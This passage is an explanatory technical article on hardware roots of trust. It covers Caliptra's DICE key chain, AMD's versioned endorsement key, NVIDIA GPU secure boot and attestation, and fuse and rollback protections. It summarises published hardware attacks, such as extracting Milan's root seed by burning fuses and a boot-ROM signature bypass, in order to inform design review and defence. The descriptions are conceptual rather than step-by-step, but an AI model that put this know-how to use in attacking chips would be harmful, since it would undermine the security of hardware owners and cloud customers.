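| Initial device identity (IDevID) | UDS | A fixed label | Manufacturer |
| Local device identity (LDevID) | IDevID's CDI | The owner's random value | IDevID key |
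| First-mutable-code key (AliasFMC) | LDevID's CDI | Hash of the first mutable code, security settings, version numbers, hashes of the signing keys | LDevID key |
| Runtime key (AliasRT) | AliasFMC's CDI | Hash of the runtime firmware and its manifest | AliasFMC key |
| Leaf keys | AliasRT's CDI | Measurements of the chip's other firmware | AliasRT key |

At each of the first three steps, the boot ROM derives an elliptic-curve key pair and an ML-DSA key pair. It clears a private key after using it to sign the next certificate. By the time any replaceable firmware runs, the IDevID and LDevID private keys are gone until the next start from power-off.

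IDevID is Caliptra's device identity key. The boot ROM computes the CDI for IDevID from the UDS and the label "idevid_cdi", then immediately clears the UDS. The computation doesn't include any firmware measurement, so the key stays the same after every update and the manufacturer's certificate stays usable. But IDevID can't be renewed, so CHIPS Alliance wants owners to depend on it as little as possible.

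LDevID also depends on the owner's random value, which Caliptra calls "field entropy" and stores in two 16-byte sets of fuses. A thief who obtained the UDS before delivery can compute IDevID, but not an LDevID that depends on a number chosen later. The Open Compute Project therefore suggests that operators attach their own certificate to LDevID.

The scheme is weakest when the owner first registers LDevID. A thief with the UDS can use IDevID to sign a certificate for a forged LDevID, and that certificate will pass verification. The owner therefore needs other evidence that the key came from the chip, such as a registration process that a remote attacker can't intercept. After that, the owner should reject any other LDevID that IDevID endorses for the same chip. Field entropy doesn't help if someone reads the fuses after the owner has written them, such as during a repair. An owner who doesn't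 write field entropy still gets an LDevID, which is no less secure than IDevID.

AliasFMC is the first key that depends on firmware. The boot ROM collects its inputs in a platform configuration register (PCR), a hardware register that firmware can add to but not overwrite with a value of its choice. It starts empty, and each new item changes it as follows:

PCR = H(old PCR ∥ new item)

The boot ROM builds a value by first adding a group of settings, including the chip's life-cycle state, whether debugging is enabled, the firmware's security version number (SVN) and the minimum SVN in the fuses. It then adds hashes of the manufacturer's and owner's signing keys and, last, the hash of the first mutable code. It uses the final value and LDevID's CDI to derive the AliasFMC key. A chip with debugging enabled therefore can't use the AliasFMC key it has in normal operation, even with identical firmware.

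The first mutable code, rather than the boot ROM, derives the runtime key. It measures the runtime firmware, computes the next CDI and signs the AliasRT certificate. It then passes the runtime key, next CDI and certificate to the runtime firmware, but not its own CDI or private key.

An accelerator has much more firmware than Caliptra's own. Caliptra's runtime firmware collects measurements of the other firmware components, derives leaf keys from those measurements, and can sign messages with a leaf key on a component's behalf. The firmware that manages a GPU's memory would affect the keys at this step.

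### When one byte of firmware changes

Suppose the manufacturer changes a single byte of Caliptra's runtime firmware, signs the new image and leaves the SVN at 5. The new firmware's hash has no visible relation to the old one. At the next start:

- IDevID, LDevID and AliasFMC stay the same, because the runtime hash is not among their inputs.
- AliasRT and all the leaf keys change.
- The certificates for IDevID, LDevID and AliasFMC remain valid, and the first mutable code signs a new one for AliasRT.

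The manufacturer does not have to issue anything. Its certificate for IDevID still leads, through the chip's own signatures, to the new runtime key.

If the byte is in the first mutable code instead, AliasFMC changes too, and so does everything after it. The boot ROM signs a new AliasFMC certificate with the LDevID key. IDevID and LDevID stay the same.

Raising a version number can change AliasFMC even when the first mutable code is identical. If the manufacturer fixes the runtime byte and also raises the SVN to 6, AliasFMC changes at the next start from power-off. Raising only the minimum SVN in the fuses also changes it. An operator that keeps a list of expected public keys could mistake such a change for a swapped chip.

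In the first example, AliasFMC hasn't changed, so its signature on the old AliasRT certificate still verifies. The updated chip can no longer produce the matching private key, but someone who stole that key before the update can present the old certificate and sign new statements. The certificate correctly lists the old firmware's hash, and the verifier is responsible for rejecting that hash.

Operators who issue their own certificates face a related choice. A certificate for LDevID stays valid through every firmware update, but the operator has to check the firmware separately. A chip with different first mutable code can't use a certificate for AliasFMC, so that certificate also serves as a firmware check, but the operator has to issue a new one after each update that changes the key.

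### Keeping stored data readable

Sealing means encrypting data so that only the same device, in an approved state, can decrypt it. A DICE key that changes whenever any byte of the firmware changes is a poor sealing key, because after each update the owner could no longer decrypt data sealed before it.

Pigweed solves this by deriving two secrets in parallel. The attestation CDI depends on five inputs: the code, its configuration, the authority that signs the firmware, the device's operating mode, and an optional hidden value. The sealing CDI uses only the ones that rarely change:

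CDI_seal = KDF(UDS, H(authority ∥ mode ∥ hidden))

OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys* describes a similar split. One chain includes the measurement of an early firmware stage, and the other includes a value that this stage chooses.

The sealing CDI is the same for every firmware version from the same signer, so an attacker who can reinstall an old version with a known vulnerability can exploit it to decrypt data that the new version sealed. Pigweed says that sealing works well only if the device also verifies its firmware at boot, and it describes keys tied to a version number as a more sophisticated option.

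Caliptra's boot ROM uses a scheme called a key ladder. It derives a starting key from LDevID's CDI, the life-cycle state and the debug setting, then applies a one-way function M − SVN times, where M is the highest SVN the design allows. Firmware with SVN 6 can read older data by applying the function once more to get the key for SVN 5, but firmware with SVN 5 can't reverse the function to get the key for SVN 6.

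Caliptra can also replace its runtime firmware without a restart, which could expose keys to an attacker. Suppose a chip starts with SVN 6, switches to vulnerable firmware with SVN 5, and switches back to 6. If the boot ROM restored the key for SVN 6, code left behind by an attacker might obtain it. The boot ROM therefore records the lowest SVN since the chip last started from power-off and provides no key for a higher SVN until the next such start.

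Caliptra's leaf keys are harder to use for sealing because they depend on the order of updates as well as on the current firmware. CHIPS Alliance gives the example of a processor that starts with version A of its microcode, the low-level code that controls how it carries out instructions, and then updates to B and C while running. After a power cycle, it starts directly with C. This changes the update history and therefore the leaf key, so data sealed under the old key can't be unsealed. To avoid this, the chip can use Caliptra to predict the new public key before the power cycle, and then reseal the data for that key. This works only if Caliptra's own firmware will be the same after the restart, because one version can't compute another version's CDI.

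### AMD's versioned key

In SEV-SNP, the newer form of its technology, AMD replaced the CEK with a Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK). SEV-SNP arrived with the "Milan" generation of server processors, and each processor signs reports with its VCEK. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) defines the key as unique to each chip running a specific combination of firmware versions. AMD doesn't explain there how the key is calculated, but Buhren and colleagues worked it out from the firmware.

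The processor starts with a 48-byte root seed, which comes from its fuses. Call this s(255). Each hash takes it one step down:

s(k − 1) = SHA-384(s(k))

Firmware with security version v gets keys derived from s(v), which takes 255 − v hashes to compute. Version 7 takes 248 hashes, and version 8 takes 247.

A processor running version 8 can hash its secret once more to get the secret for version 7, because s(7) = SHA-384(s(8)). An attacker who steals the secret for version 7 would have to reverse SHA-384 to get the one for version 8, and nobody knows how to do that. If newer versions used more hashes instead of fewer, the attacker could compute the secret for every future version.

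AMD deliberately lets new firmware compute the keys of older versions. To support older software, the host can ask the processor to report a lower firmware version than the one it is running, but the firmware refuses requests for a higher one. According to *amd sev*, documentation from the confidential computing software vendor enclaive, this also allows secrets to move from an old version to the current one.

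The real calculation covers several pieces of firmware. The version string has eight numbers, and on Milan four are reserved. The others are for the bootloader of AMD's security processor, its trusted execution environment, the SEV-SNP firmware and the main processor's microcode. For the first number, v, the security processor hashes the seed 255 − v times, adds eight zero bytes to the front of the result and hashes it again. It then repeats the process for each remaining number.

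The zero bytes separate the hash chains. Without them, the component versions would affect the key only through the total number of hashes. For two adjacent components, versions 7 and 8 would take 248 + 247 = 495 hashes, and versions 8 and 7 would also take 495, so both combinations would produce the same key.

With the bootloader at version 3, SEV-SNP firmware at 8, microcode at 115 and everything else at 0, the eight chains take 1,914 hashes. Seven more hashes separate the chains and one finishes the calculation, for a total of 1,922. A key derivation function with the label "sev-versioned-chip-endorsement-key" then turns the result into the 56 bytes for the key pair.

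Because of the order of the components, firmware that lowers the bootloader's version by one can restart all the later chains from the top. It can then compute a valid key for an old bootloader with SEV-SNP firmware and microcode at version 255. Buhren and colleagues don't consider this a vulnerability, because an insecure bootloader could leak those secrets anyway. But a verifier that checked only the microcode version would accept a worthless report, so its policy has to set a minimum version for every component.

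AMD's key service certifies a processor's VCEK, because the processor can't certify it the way a DICE chip certifies its next layer. The verifier or the host sends the service the chip's identifier and version numbers, and the service creates a certificate on request. It also issues certificates for versions that AMD hasn't released yet, so that customers can fetch them before an update. For a Milan chip, the service accepts 2^29, or about 537 million, combinations of version numbers. AMD could hardly have stored that many public keys for each chip, so it presumably keeps the chip's seed or some equivalent secret and computes each public key when someone asks for a certificate. Caliptra's manufacturer doesn't need a copy of the chip's secret once it has certified IDevID.

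AMD also offers cloud companies an alternative, the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key. It comes from a seed that AMD holds for each company, rather than from one in the chip. As Shen and Qin note, the company delivers this key to the processor over a channel that the VCEK protects, so it is no safer than the VCEK.

### What depends on the root seed

This assumes that the root seed never leaves the boot ROM's control. The boot ROM is supposed to compute the value for the current version, erase the values for higher versions and lock the seed before any other firmware runs. An attacker with the seed can compute the VCEK for every version, including ones that AMD hasn't written yet, so an update can't produce a key the attacker doesn't have. The assumption has failed on Milan, where researchers have extracted secrets that yield the key for any version, first with physical access and later with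 software alone.

DICE depends on the same assumption about the UDS. A thief with the UDS can compute the CDI for any firmware from that firmware's hash. On a Caliptra chip, the thief would also need the owner's field entropy to derive LDevID and the keys that depend on it.

The designs differ in how they handle a smaller leak, in which an attacker gets only the secrets that the current firmware can access.

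| | Fused signing key | DICE | Version chain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What a thief can imitate | The chip with any firmware, permanently | The chip with that firmware | The chip with that version or any older one |
| After a firmware update | Same key and certificate | New key after any change to the code; the chip certifies it | New key only if the SVN rises; AMD certifies it |
| Sealing stored data | Old and new firmware can both read everything | Updates make data unreadable unless the chip has a separate sealing secret | New firmware can read old data, but old firmware can't read new data |

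In the DICE column, the damage depends on which layer's secret leaks. A thief who gets AliasRT's CDI from a Caliptra chip can imitate only that runtime firmware and the components whose keys come from it. With AliasFMC's CDI, the thief can also compute the keys for any runtime firmware, until an update changes the first mutable code or its SVN.

For attestation, DICE identifies firmware more precisely than AMD's scheme does. Two builds of AMD's firmware with the same SVN have the same VCEK, so a verifier can't tell from the key which one is running. A firmware fix also protects the key only if AMD raises the SVN. A DICE key changes automatically whenever the firmware does, but the verifier has to maintain a list of acceptable hashes, which is more work than checking for a minimum version number.

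For stored data, the version chain is better because it lets the owner update firmware without losing data and still shuts out old firmware. The two methods work well together. Caliptra uses DICE for its identity keys and a version chain for the keys that must survive updates.

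## Checking firmware at boot and keeping the secret from it

Deriving keys from firmware measurements works only if the boot code measures the firmware correctly and then prevents it from reading the secret. On an accelerator, the host supplies much of that firmware, so the chip has to do both while handling files that an attacker may have chosen.

### Verified boot and measured boot

Verified boot refuses to run code without a valid signature. Measured boot records the code's hash before running it and leaves the judgement to whoever reads the record. Suppose a hostile host offers the chip one of three firmware images:

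| Image | Verified boot alone | Measured boot alone | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current, signed | Runs | Runs; verifier accepts it | Runs; verifier accepts it |
| Old and flawed, signed | Runs, and no remote party can tell | Runs; verifier rejects it | Runs; verifier rejects it |
| Attacker's own, unsigned | Does not run | Runs; verifier rejects it | Does not run |

Signature checks are still needed even though measured boot alone can expose both bad images. Measured boot exposes them only if somebody reads the report, and by then the attacker's code has already run on the chip. That code could have searched for a way to read the fused secret or permanently changed the fuses. AMD's Milan processors leaked their root seed to code running under a firmware version that any careful verifier would have rejected.

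Measurement also provides a backup when a signature check is broken. For example, AMD disclosed that a faulty signature check in the ROM code that loads microcode updates could let a local administrator load malicious microcode. AMD released a fix, and the owner of a confidential virtual machine can confirm from the attestation report that the server has it.

Signatures also don't cover settings, which NVIDIA calls "knobs" on its GPUs. These control features such as memory error correction and confidential computing mode. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, software can change them without a firmware update. Correctly signed firmware may therefore start in an unsafe configuration, and the verifier can detect this only if the chip measures the configuration too.

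A missing measurement is dangerous because it makes the machine look more trustworthy in the report than it is. Caliptra's boot ROM can hold up to eight measurements of other components before Caliptra's own firmware starts. If a chip needs to store more than eight, CHIPS Alliance requires the chip to disable attestation until the next start from power-off.

### How an NVIDIA GPU starts

On NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, a small dedicated processor called the Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts the chain of checks. Most of the GPU's management firmware runs on another processor, the GPU System Processor (GSP). The kernel documentation and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, which examined an H100, together give this sequence:

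1. When the GPU gets power, the FSP starts from its boot ROM without waiting for the host. The ROM authenticates the FSP's own firmware. Some boards have a separate security controller that authenticates this firmware as well.
2. The host's driver checks a register repeatedly until the FSP is ready.
3. The driver puts two signed images into ordinary system memory. One is the GSP's first mutable code, and the other is the resource manager, the large program that runs the GPU.
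4. The driver sends the FSP a message with the location of the first mutable code, its SHA-384 hash, a public key, a signature and some start-up parameters.
5. The FSP copies the first mutable code, verifies its signature and starts it.
6. The first mutable code copies the resource manager into the GPU's memory, verifies it and starts it.

The kernel documentation expands FMC as "Falcon Microcontroller", while *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* expands it as "First Mutable Code". The FSP's firmware runs earlier, so the FMC is the first mutable code of the GSP rather than of the whole GPU.

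NVIDIA distributes both images with its driver, which makes updates easy but exposes the files to the attacker. The system memory in step 3 is unprotected, so a hostile hypervisor can alter the images even when the driver runs inside a confidential virtual machine. An altered image should fail its signature check.

The FSP copies the image from system memory before checking it, so it can check the same bytes that will run. The copy has to be somewhere the host can't write. If the FSP checked the image in system memory first, the host could replace it before the FSP copied it.

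An attacker could send a different public key along with a matching signature, so the GPU has to compare the key in the message with something fixed in its silicon, such as a hash in the boot ROM or fuses. The kernel documentation mentions that the FSP checks the signature against the supplied key and hash, but doesn't specify what it checks the key against, which is one of the first things a reviewer should ask NVIDIA.

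The driver also calculates how much memory the firmware will need, and the first mutable code uses these sizes to reserve space. NVIDIA can't sign the sizes in advance, so the firmware has to treat them as untrusted input. If a size is too small, a correctly signed program could write outside its own memory.

The GPU therefore rejects unsigned code even if the host is dishonest. The host can still refuse to start the GPU, which is outside NVIDIA's threat model, or supply an old signed image, which the measurements should reveal.

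On the older Ampere generation, the driver had to extract code from the card's start-up firmware and guide several processors through several stages. In the newer sequence, a single message replaces most of this work, which should give a hostile driver fewer chances to interfere.

Less is public about how the GPU protects its secret. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* concludes, partly from NVIDIA's patents, that only a third processor, SEC2, can access the fused identity key. The GSP reportedly starts SEC2, but the handover happens inside the chip, and NVIDIA has not documented it. Outsiders can't check when the GPU locks the key or what could access it beforehand. These protections are easier to examine in open designs.

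### Fixing the signing key

A boot ROM uses a trusted public key to check the firmware's signature. The key is not secret, but nobody should be able to replace it. An RSA key of the size NVIDIA uses takes 384 bytes, while its SHA-384 hash takes only 48, so chips commonly store the hash, and the firmware image carries the full key. The boot ROM hashes that key, compares the result with the stored hash, and uses the key to check the signature only if the two match.

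Caliptra's manufacturer writes the hashes of its signing keys into the fuses. If one key leaks, the manufacturer can revoke it and sign with the next. An owner can also have the hash of their own key in the fuses, and Caliptra will then run only firmware that both the manufacturer and the owner have signed. A thief with the manufacturer's signing key would then still need the owner's signature.

### Keys that firmware can use but not read

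In Caliptra's threat model, CHIPS Alliance assumes that an attacker who wants the most valuable secrets already controls all the replaceable firmware on the chip, including Caliptra's own. Erasing keys from memory at the right moment is not enough to stop this attacker, because the firmware needs some keys while it runs.

Caliptra therefore keeps its keys in a key vault, hardware storage that the processor can't read. Firmware refers to each key by a handle, which is essentially the number of its slot. To sign a message, the firmware gives the message and the handle to a signing circuit. The circuit fetches the key directly from the vault and returns only the signature. According to a 2023 presentation at the chip conference Hot Chips, even the boot ROM gets handles rather than keys.

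The vault also limits what each key can do and can, for example, restrict a key to elliptic-curve signing. Without such limits, malicious firmware might be able to get a signing key without reading the vault. It would send the key to the encryption circuit as ordinary data, encrypt it with a password of its own and decrypt the result.

Caliptra protects its measurement registers in a similar way. Firmware can request that the hardware sign them, but it can't choose the key or change the values being signed.

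Trusted Firmware-M's *RSE key management* describes a similar arrangement in Arm's security processor. Code in the boot ROM can fill a key slot and then lock it against reading and writing, so later, less trusted code can use the key but not copy it. The encryption circuit receives the key in a register that software can't read. The chip can also disable a hardware slot until the next hard reset, which is useful for a key that nothing after the boot ROM should use.

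A key vault prevents keys from being copied, but while an attacker controls the runtime firmware, they can still have false statements signed with any key that firmware is allowed to use.

### Locks, counters and debug access

Fuses need separate locks for reading and writing. A read lock is often a latch, a circuit that stays set until the power goes off. The boot ROM reads the secret, sets the latch, and only then starts other code. A write lock has to be permanent, because an attacker who can burn more bits can discover a secret by watching how the chip's keys change.

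According to OpenTitan's *Programmer’s Guide*, its fuse controller also checks whether a word is blank and blocks the write if the word already holds data. The guide gives this reason: writing twice could damage the memory. The check should also stop someone from burning additional bits into a stored secret.

Error-correcting codes give some protection against altered fuses, because a random change usually makes the stored code invalid. They do not replace a lock, because an attacker could look for a change that produces another valid code and weakens a signing key. OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)* describes this attack as unlikely to succeed but possible.

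A rollback counter stops the chip from running old firmware. Since a burned fuse bit can't be unburned, the simplest counter is the number of burned bits. For example, 00000111 means 3, and burning one more bit gives 00001111, or 4. The boot ROM rejects any firmware whose security version number (SVN) is below the count. This is stricter than a version chain, which lets old firmware run but gives it different keys.

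Nobody can lower the counter, so the owner can't return to the old version if the new firmware has a serious fault. An attacker who can burn counter bits could also raise the minimum above every existing version and make the chip useless. OpenTitan requires its boot code to close access to the fuses before running the owner's software, partly to prevent this.

Designers also have to protect the lock itself. AMD (2026) disclosed a flaw in its SEV firmware that could let a privileged attacker change a lock bit and then downgrade the firmware.

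Once a Caliptra chip has cleared its secrets and opened the debug port, it can return to normal operation only through a power cycle. Otherwise, code that someone loaded through the port might still be in memory when the real secrets became available again.

### What reviewers found in Caliptra

These protections still depend on correct code. *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler et al., 2023), a review by NCC Group, reported 26 findings after 30 person-days of testing. Two were high risk, five medium, six low and 13 informational.

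One high-risk finding was a way around the signature check. The boot ROM used a hashing circuit shared with other parts of the chip. A lock was supposed to keep those parts from using it while the ROM was working, but the ROM didn't test and take the lock in a single step. It could also read the circuit's result while another component held the lock. A malicious component could exploit these flaws to make the ROM verify a clean image but load a malicious one.

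This is the same kind of error as checking an image in system memory and copying it later. Kisliakov and colleagues recommended removing the other components' access to the hashing circuit rather than just improving the lock.

The other high-risk finding concerned the runtime service that derives keys for the chip's other firmware. Adding a component to one branch of the measurement tree could change the key of a component in another branch. The chip could then sign with a key that didn't match the certificate it returned, so attestation would fail.

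Among the smaller findings, a standard function for filling memory with zeros didn't always do so, and some error conditions left memory uncleared. A copy of a key can therefore remain after use even if the design specifies that the key is erased, which is a good reason to keep keys in a vault rather than in ordinary memory.

The review also questioned whether Caliptra was the root of trust for measuring the rest of the chip. Another processor loaded Caliptra's firmware, and Caliptra had no way to verify what that processor was running. Anyone relying on the measurements therefore had to trust that processor too. Version 2 adds a mode in which Caliptra receives its own firmware through a dedicated interface and then authorises the other processor's firmware.

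The review's summary lists every finding as fixed, but the detailed list marks one informational item as an accepted risk. The reviewers did not have time to read all the hundreds of "unsafe" blocks, where a programmer can bypass Rust's memory checks. They focused on the firmware and looked at the hardware only when they needed to, so the report is not strong evidence that the key vault is sound.

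The signature bypass is the most instructive result because Caliptra's boot ROM could run unsigned firmware even though its designers used a memory-safe language and published their code. If the error had reached a finished chip, no firmware update could have corrected the ROM.

### How Milan lost its root seed

AMD's Milan processors had several such errors in finished chips. In May 2026, Shen and Qin published a software-only attack that ran code on the security processor and then recovered the root seed.

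The study tested EPYC 7413 processors on a Tyan S8036GM2NE server board. The attacker has full control of the host and can rewrite the memory chip that stores its firmware without opening the case, for instance through the server's remote management controller. Confidential virtual machines are supposed to withstand this kind of attacker.

The attack first exploited a mistake in how AMD signed the firmware that it distributed in encrypted form. On the earlier Zen 1 processors, the signature covered the decrypted code, but on Milan it covered the encrypted version. Someone who could alter the decryption key could therefore change what the processor ran without invalidating the signature.

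AMD protected the decryption key with a message authentication code, but the same secret both creates and checks the code. That secret was identical in every Milan processor, so anyone who extracted it from one could produce valid codes for all of them. A public-key signature would have avoided this, because the chip would have held only the key for checking signatures. On its Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors, AMD added a hash of the decrypted firmware to the signed header, which fixes the problem.

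The boot ROM made matters worse by leaving rejected firmware in memory. If the main bootloader failed its check, the ROM tried a backup copy without erasing the first, so an attacker who found a way to jump to the rejected code could still run it.

AMD had disclosed the decryption flaw in 2021. It stopped distributing encrypted firmware for Milan and raised the bootloader's SVN. But Milan has no rollback counter for this bootloader, so an attacker can still install the old version. AMD was relying on the version chain to contain the damage, and Shen and Qin agree that this would have worked if the root seed had stayed secret.

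The seed did not stay secret, because AMD had protected its fuses against reading but not writing. Attempts to read the fuses returned only zeros, but the bootloader contained a function for burning fuses, which server manufacturers use to bind a processor to their own firmware. With the factory settings, the same hardware could burn the fuses that held the seed.

Shen and Qin found two ways to exploit this. One was to recover the seed bit by bit by burning its fuses. AMD had designed error correction and a checksum for the seed, which could have limited how many bits an attacker could change, but neither was enabled on the processors.

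The other way used an undocumented setting. Milan's boot ROM normally contains the hash of AMD's public key, but a hash in a particular set of fuses takes priority over it. An attacker who wrote the hash of their own key to those fuses could sign a program in AMD's place and give it the highest possible version number. The processor gives a program with that version number the root seed itself.

Either method lets the attacker sign valid attestation reports for any firmware version, so requiring the latest version doesn't protect a customer. Burning the fuses permanently changes the processor, but a remote customer can't detect this because they see only the signed report.

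AMD has not treated the seed extraction as a new problem. Shen and Qin reported the code-execution step on 6 January 2026 and the fuse flaw on 8 April. On 29 April, AMD replied that its internal expert saw no need for action because the attack first requires the code-execution step, which relies on a vulnerability AMD had already disclosed.

AMD's public notice, *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), covers only the code-execution step. AMD calls this a legacy attack that it mitigated in 2021 and that is not possible on firmware from version MilanPI 1.0.0.3 onward. For the related Threadripper PRO 5000-series workstation processors, AMD recommends preventing unauthorised changes to the memory chip that holds the firmware.

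AMD is right that the fuse attack depends on the earlier flaw, but that doesn't justify inaction, because the version chain was supposed to limit the damage from such flaws in old firmware. AMD's statement about modern firmware also offers limited reassurance when the attacker chooses which firmware to install. An owner who keeps control of the host can prevent that, but a customer renting a confidential virtual machine wants to avoid depending on the host's owner.

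The decryption flaw does not affect AMD's Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors. The experiments covered only Milan, so they do not show whether later processors would block the same writes to the fuses if an attacker found another way to run code.

For future chips, Shen and Qin recommend write-protecting the seed's fuses, making integrity checks mandatory and removing the setting that replaces AMD's public key. They also suggest including that public key in the key derivation, or measuring the firmware as DICE does. With either change, firmware signed with a substitute key would get different secrets from AMD's own firmware. The DICE approach would make it harder for AMD to support older versions or to release several builds under one SVN. None of these changes can fix the Milan processors already in use, so replacing the hardware may be the only full remedy.

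### Genuine firmware, false answers

A security processor can also fail even when it runs genuine firmware and keeps its seed secret. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes another software-only attack on SEV-SNP. At start-up, AMD's security processor prepares a table that records which virtual machine owns each page of memory. The attack changes the processor's internal routing so that the security processor's reads and writes go to a device the attacker controls instead of to memory.

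The start-up checks pass even though the real memory protections were never set up. A malicious hypervisor can then read and change the memory of confidential virtual machines or forge attestation reports. Verified and measured boot deal with the identity of the code, but neither can establish that its instructions reached the right hardware. XCA had described earlier attacks on the same routing system, so a designer should lock the routing before the security processor relies on it.

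### What nobody can patch

A manufacturer can replace flawed firmware, even if old copies remain a problem, but a flaw in the boot ROM lasts as long as the chip. MITRE's catalogue of threats to embedded devices lists this problem as *TID-220*, "Unpatchable Hardware Root of Trust".

In 2018, the security researcher Katherine Temkin disclosed a flaw in the boot ROM of NVIDIA's Tegra X1, the processor in the Nintendo Switch games console. The flaw was in the USB recovery mode, which is used to restore a device that no longer starts. An attacker with access to the USB port could run code before the chip's locks took effect and read secrets from its fuses. The Register's *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one* (2018) reported that the ROM could accept minor patches in the factory but not afterwards. Nintendo could therefore fix only newly made consoles.

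Temkin believed at the time that the flaw did not affect the next chip, the Tegra X2. But in December 2025, Katze's *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain* described a flaw in the X2's own USB recovery mode that lets an attacker run code at the highest privilege level. The flaw affects every Tegra X2, including those in the Magic Leap One headset and Tesla's Autopilot 2 and 2.5 hardware.

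NVIDIA can't fix this with an update. Red Hot Cyber's *NVIDIA Tegra X2 Vulnerability* (2026) notes that the attacker needs physical access to the USB port and that the chip, launched in 2016, is no longer in production. Both facts limit the damage, but cars and headsets that contain the chip remain vulnerable.

The Tegra flaws are relevant because two generations of NVIDIA boot ROM had serious errors in the same feature, recovery mode. A recovery mode has to accept outside data when the chip has the fewest defences. It is also rarely used, so ordinary operation is unlikely to reveal its bugs. Tegra processors are not data-centre GPUs, and neither flaw is evidence of a flaw in the FSP.

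Keeping the X2's boot ROM secret didn't prevent the discovery either. Katze extracted the code by inducing faults in the chip, then studied it and found the flaw. A company that keeps its boot ROM private makes such discoveries harder, but it also gives up the chance for outside reviewers to find errors before manufacture, as NCC Group did with Caliptra.

Designers can reduce the damage from a flaw in the firmware-loading code by having the chip use the secret before it accepts any outside data. Caliptra derives its identity keys and clears the unique device secret before its ROM accepts firmware. An attacker who exploited such a flaw would find that secret already cleared, but might still misuse the keys that the ROM needs to certify the next layer.

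Designers could also let fuses supply small corrections to the ROM. This could fix a chip after manufacture, but anyone able to write those fuses could change the root of trust, much as Milan's replacement-key setting allowed. CHIPS Alliance requires chips to record any such patches as measurements if they load before Caliptra's firmware, so that a verifier can at least see them.

### Questions for a design review

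A buyer or reviewer could put these questions to a chip maker:

- Does the signature cover the exact code that will run, after any decryption?
- Does the chip copy firmware out of the host's reach before checking it, and erase it if the check fails?
- What fixed value identifies the manufacturer's signing key, and can any fuse or setting override it?
- After the boot ROM finishes, can any code read the secret's fuses, write to them or change their locks?
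- Does the chip refuse old firmware, or does it only give that firmware different keys?
- If an attacker controls all the replaceable firmware, which keys can they copy, and which can they only use?
- Which external interfaces can send data to the boot ROM before it has locked the secret?
- Are all the protections in the design switched on in the chips that customers receive?

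## Proving the chip's identity to a remote party

An accelerator that has started correctly still has to prove it to a remote party, such as the machine that holds the decryption key for a company's model weights. All the evidence passes through the host, which may be hostile and can alter, record or replace any message.

NVIDIA's H100 is a good worked example because *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* extracted its certificates and reports from a running system.

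### The H100's two keys

The H100 signs its reports with an attestation key that changes with its firmware. It certifies that key with a permanent device identity key, which the factory burns into the chip's fuses. As with Caliptra, the manufacturer has to certify only the permanent key.

The full chain has five certificates. The GPU supplies the attestation and device identity certificates, and the driver supplies the provisioner, model and root certificates. Each certificate after the first contains the public key used to check the signature on the one before it. NVIDIA signs the root certificate with the root's own key because there is no certificate above it.

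### A fresh challenge

The verifier starts by sending a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The GPU includes the nonce in its report and signs the report. Without a nonce, an attacker could save a good report, install old firmware with a known vulnerability, and send the saved report whenever a verifier asked for one.

The nonce has to be long as well as random. If it had only 32 bits, an attacker could collect a billion reports with different nonces while the GPU was running good firmware, and would then have an answer ready for about 23% of future challenges. Intel (2026), whose Trust Authority service checks attestation evidence for customers, describes a 32-byte nonce format for NVIDIA GPUs. At that length (256 bits), the same collection would be useless.

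The party that will release the secret should choose the nonce or at least contribute to it. If host software can choose it freely, an attacker can reuse the nonce from a saved report and replay that report.

### A chain that ends at a trusted root

The verifier then collects the certificates. Without them, it could not detect a forged report that had the right contents and nonce but was signed with a key generated on a laptop.

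A complete certificate chain does not by itself prove the chip's identity, because anyone can create a root certificate. An attacker who controls the driver could make all five certificates and put NVIDIA's name on them. The verifier therefore discards the root it receives and uses a trusted local copy of NVIDIA's root instead. The forged chain then fails because NVIDIA's root key did not sign any part of it.

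The verifier also checks NVIDIA's online status service to see whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked. Without this check, a thief could keep using a GPU's stolen key even after NVIDIA had discovered the theft and revoked the certificate. Expiry dates can't replace the check because they can be too far away. In a sample result that Intel publishes, the GPU's certificate chain expires on December 31, 9999.

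An attacker on the network might save a favourable status reply and resend it after the revocation. To detect this, the status request has its own nonce. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which lists the checks in its verification results, includes whether the reply contained that nonce and had a valid signature. An attacker could also block the reply, so the verifier has to treat a missing reply as a failure.

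### The report and its 64 measurements

The verifier can now check the report's signature with the public key in the attestation certificate. Without this check, the host could replace the measurements in a genuine report with the values the verifier expects.

The verifier can also compare the firmware identifier in the attestation certificate with the one in the report. Suppose an attacker steals an attestation key through a bug in old firmware and uses it to sign a report with the latest measurements. The signature and certificate are valid, but the certificate still identifies the old firmware. The comparison should expose the mismatch, provided the verifier also confirms that the report's identifier and measurements belong to the same firmware version.

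The measurements are in 64 records. Each contains a size field, a code for the type of measurement, and the hash of a component, such as a piece of firmware or part of the configuration. NVIDIA publishes the expected values in signed files called reference integrity manifests (RIMs) so that verifiers can check the hashes. The verifier reads the version identifiers in the report and downloads two manifests, one for the firmware that comes with the driver and one for the VBIOS, the start-up firmware stored on the card.

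If the verifier doesn't compare the hashes in the report's records with those in the manifests, a GPU with vulnerable firmware can pass with an accurate report. The verifier also needs to check the manifests' own certificate chain, again using a local root. Otherwise, an attacker could supply a manifest that lists the hashes of vulnerable firmware as correct. NVIDIA's results also show whether the two manifests conflict, meaning that both give a value for the same record.

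Old firmware may still produce a match unless NVIDIA has withdrawn its manifest or revoked the manifest's certificate. The verifier selects each manifest by the version in the report, so it compares an old release with that release's own expected values. A customer who wants to exclude old firmware should therefore set minimum versions. NVIDIA's results include the driver version, the VBIOS version, whether secure boot is on and whether debugging is off, so a policy can test all four.

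If every check succeeds, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state and start sending it work.

### An encrypted session with 44 keys

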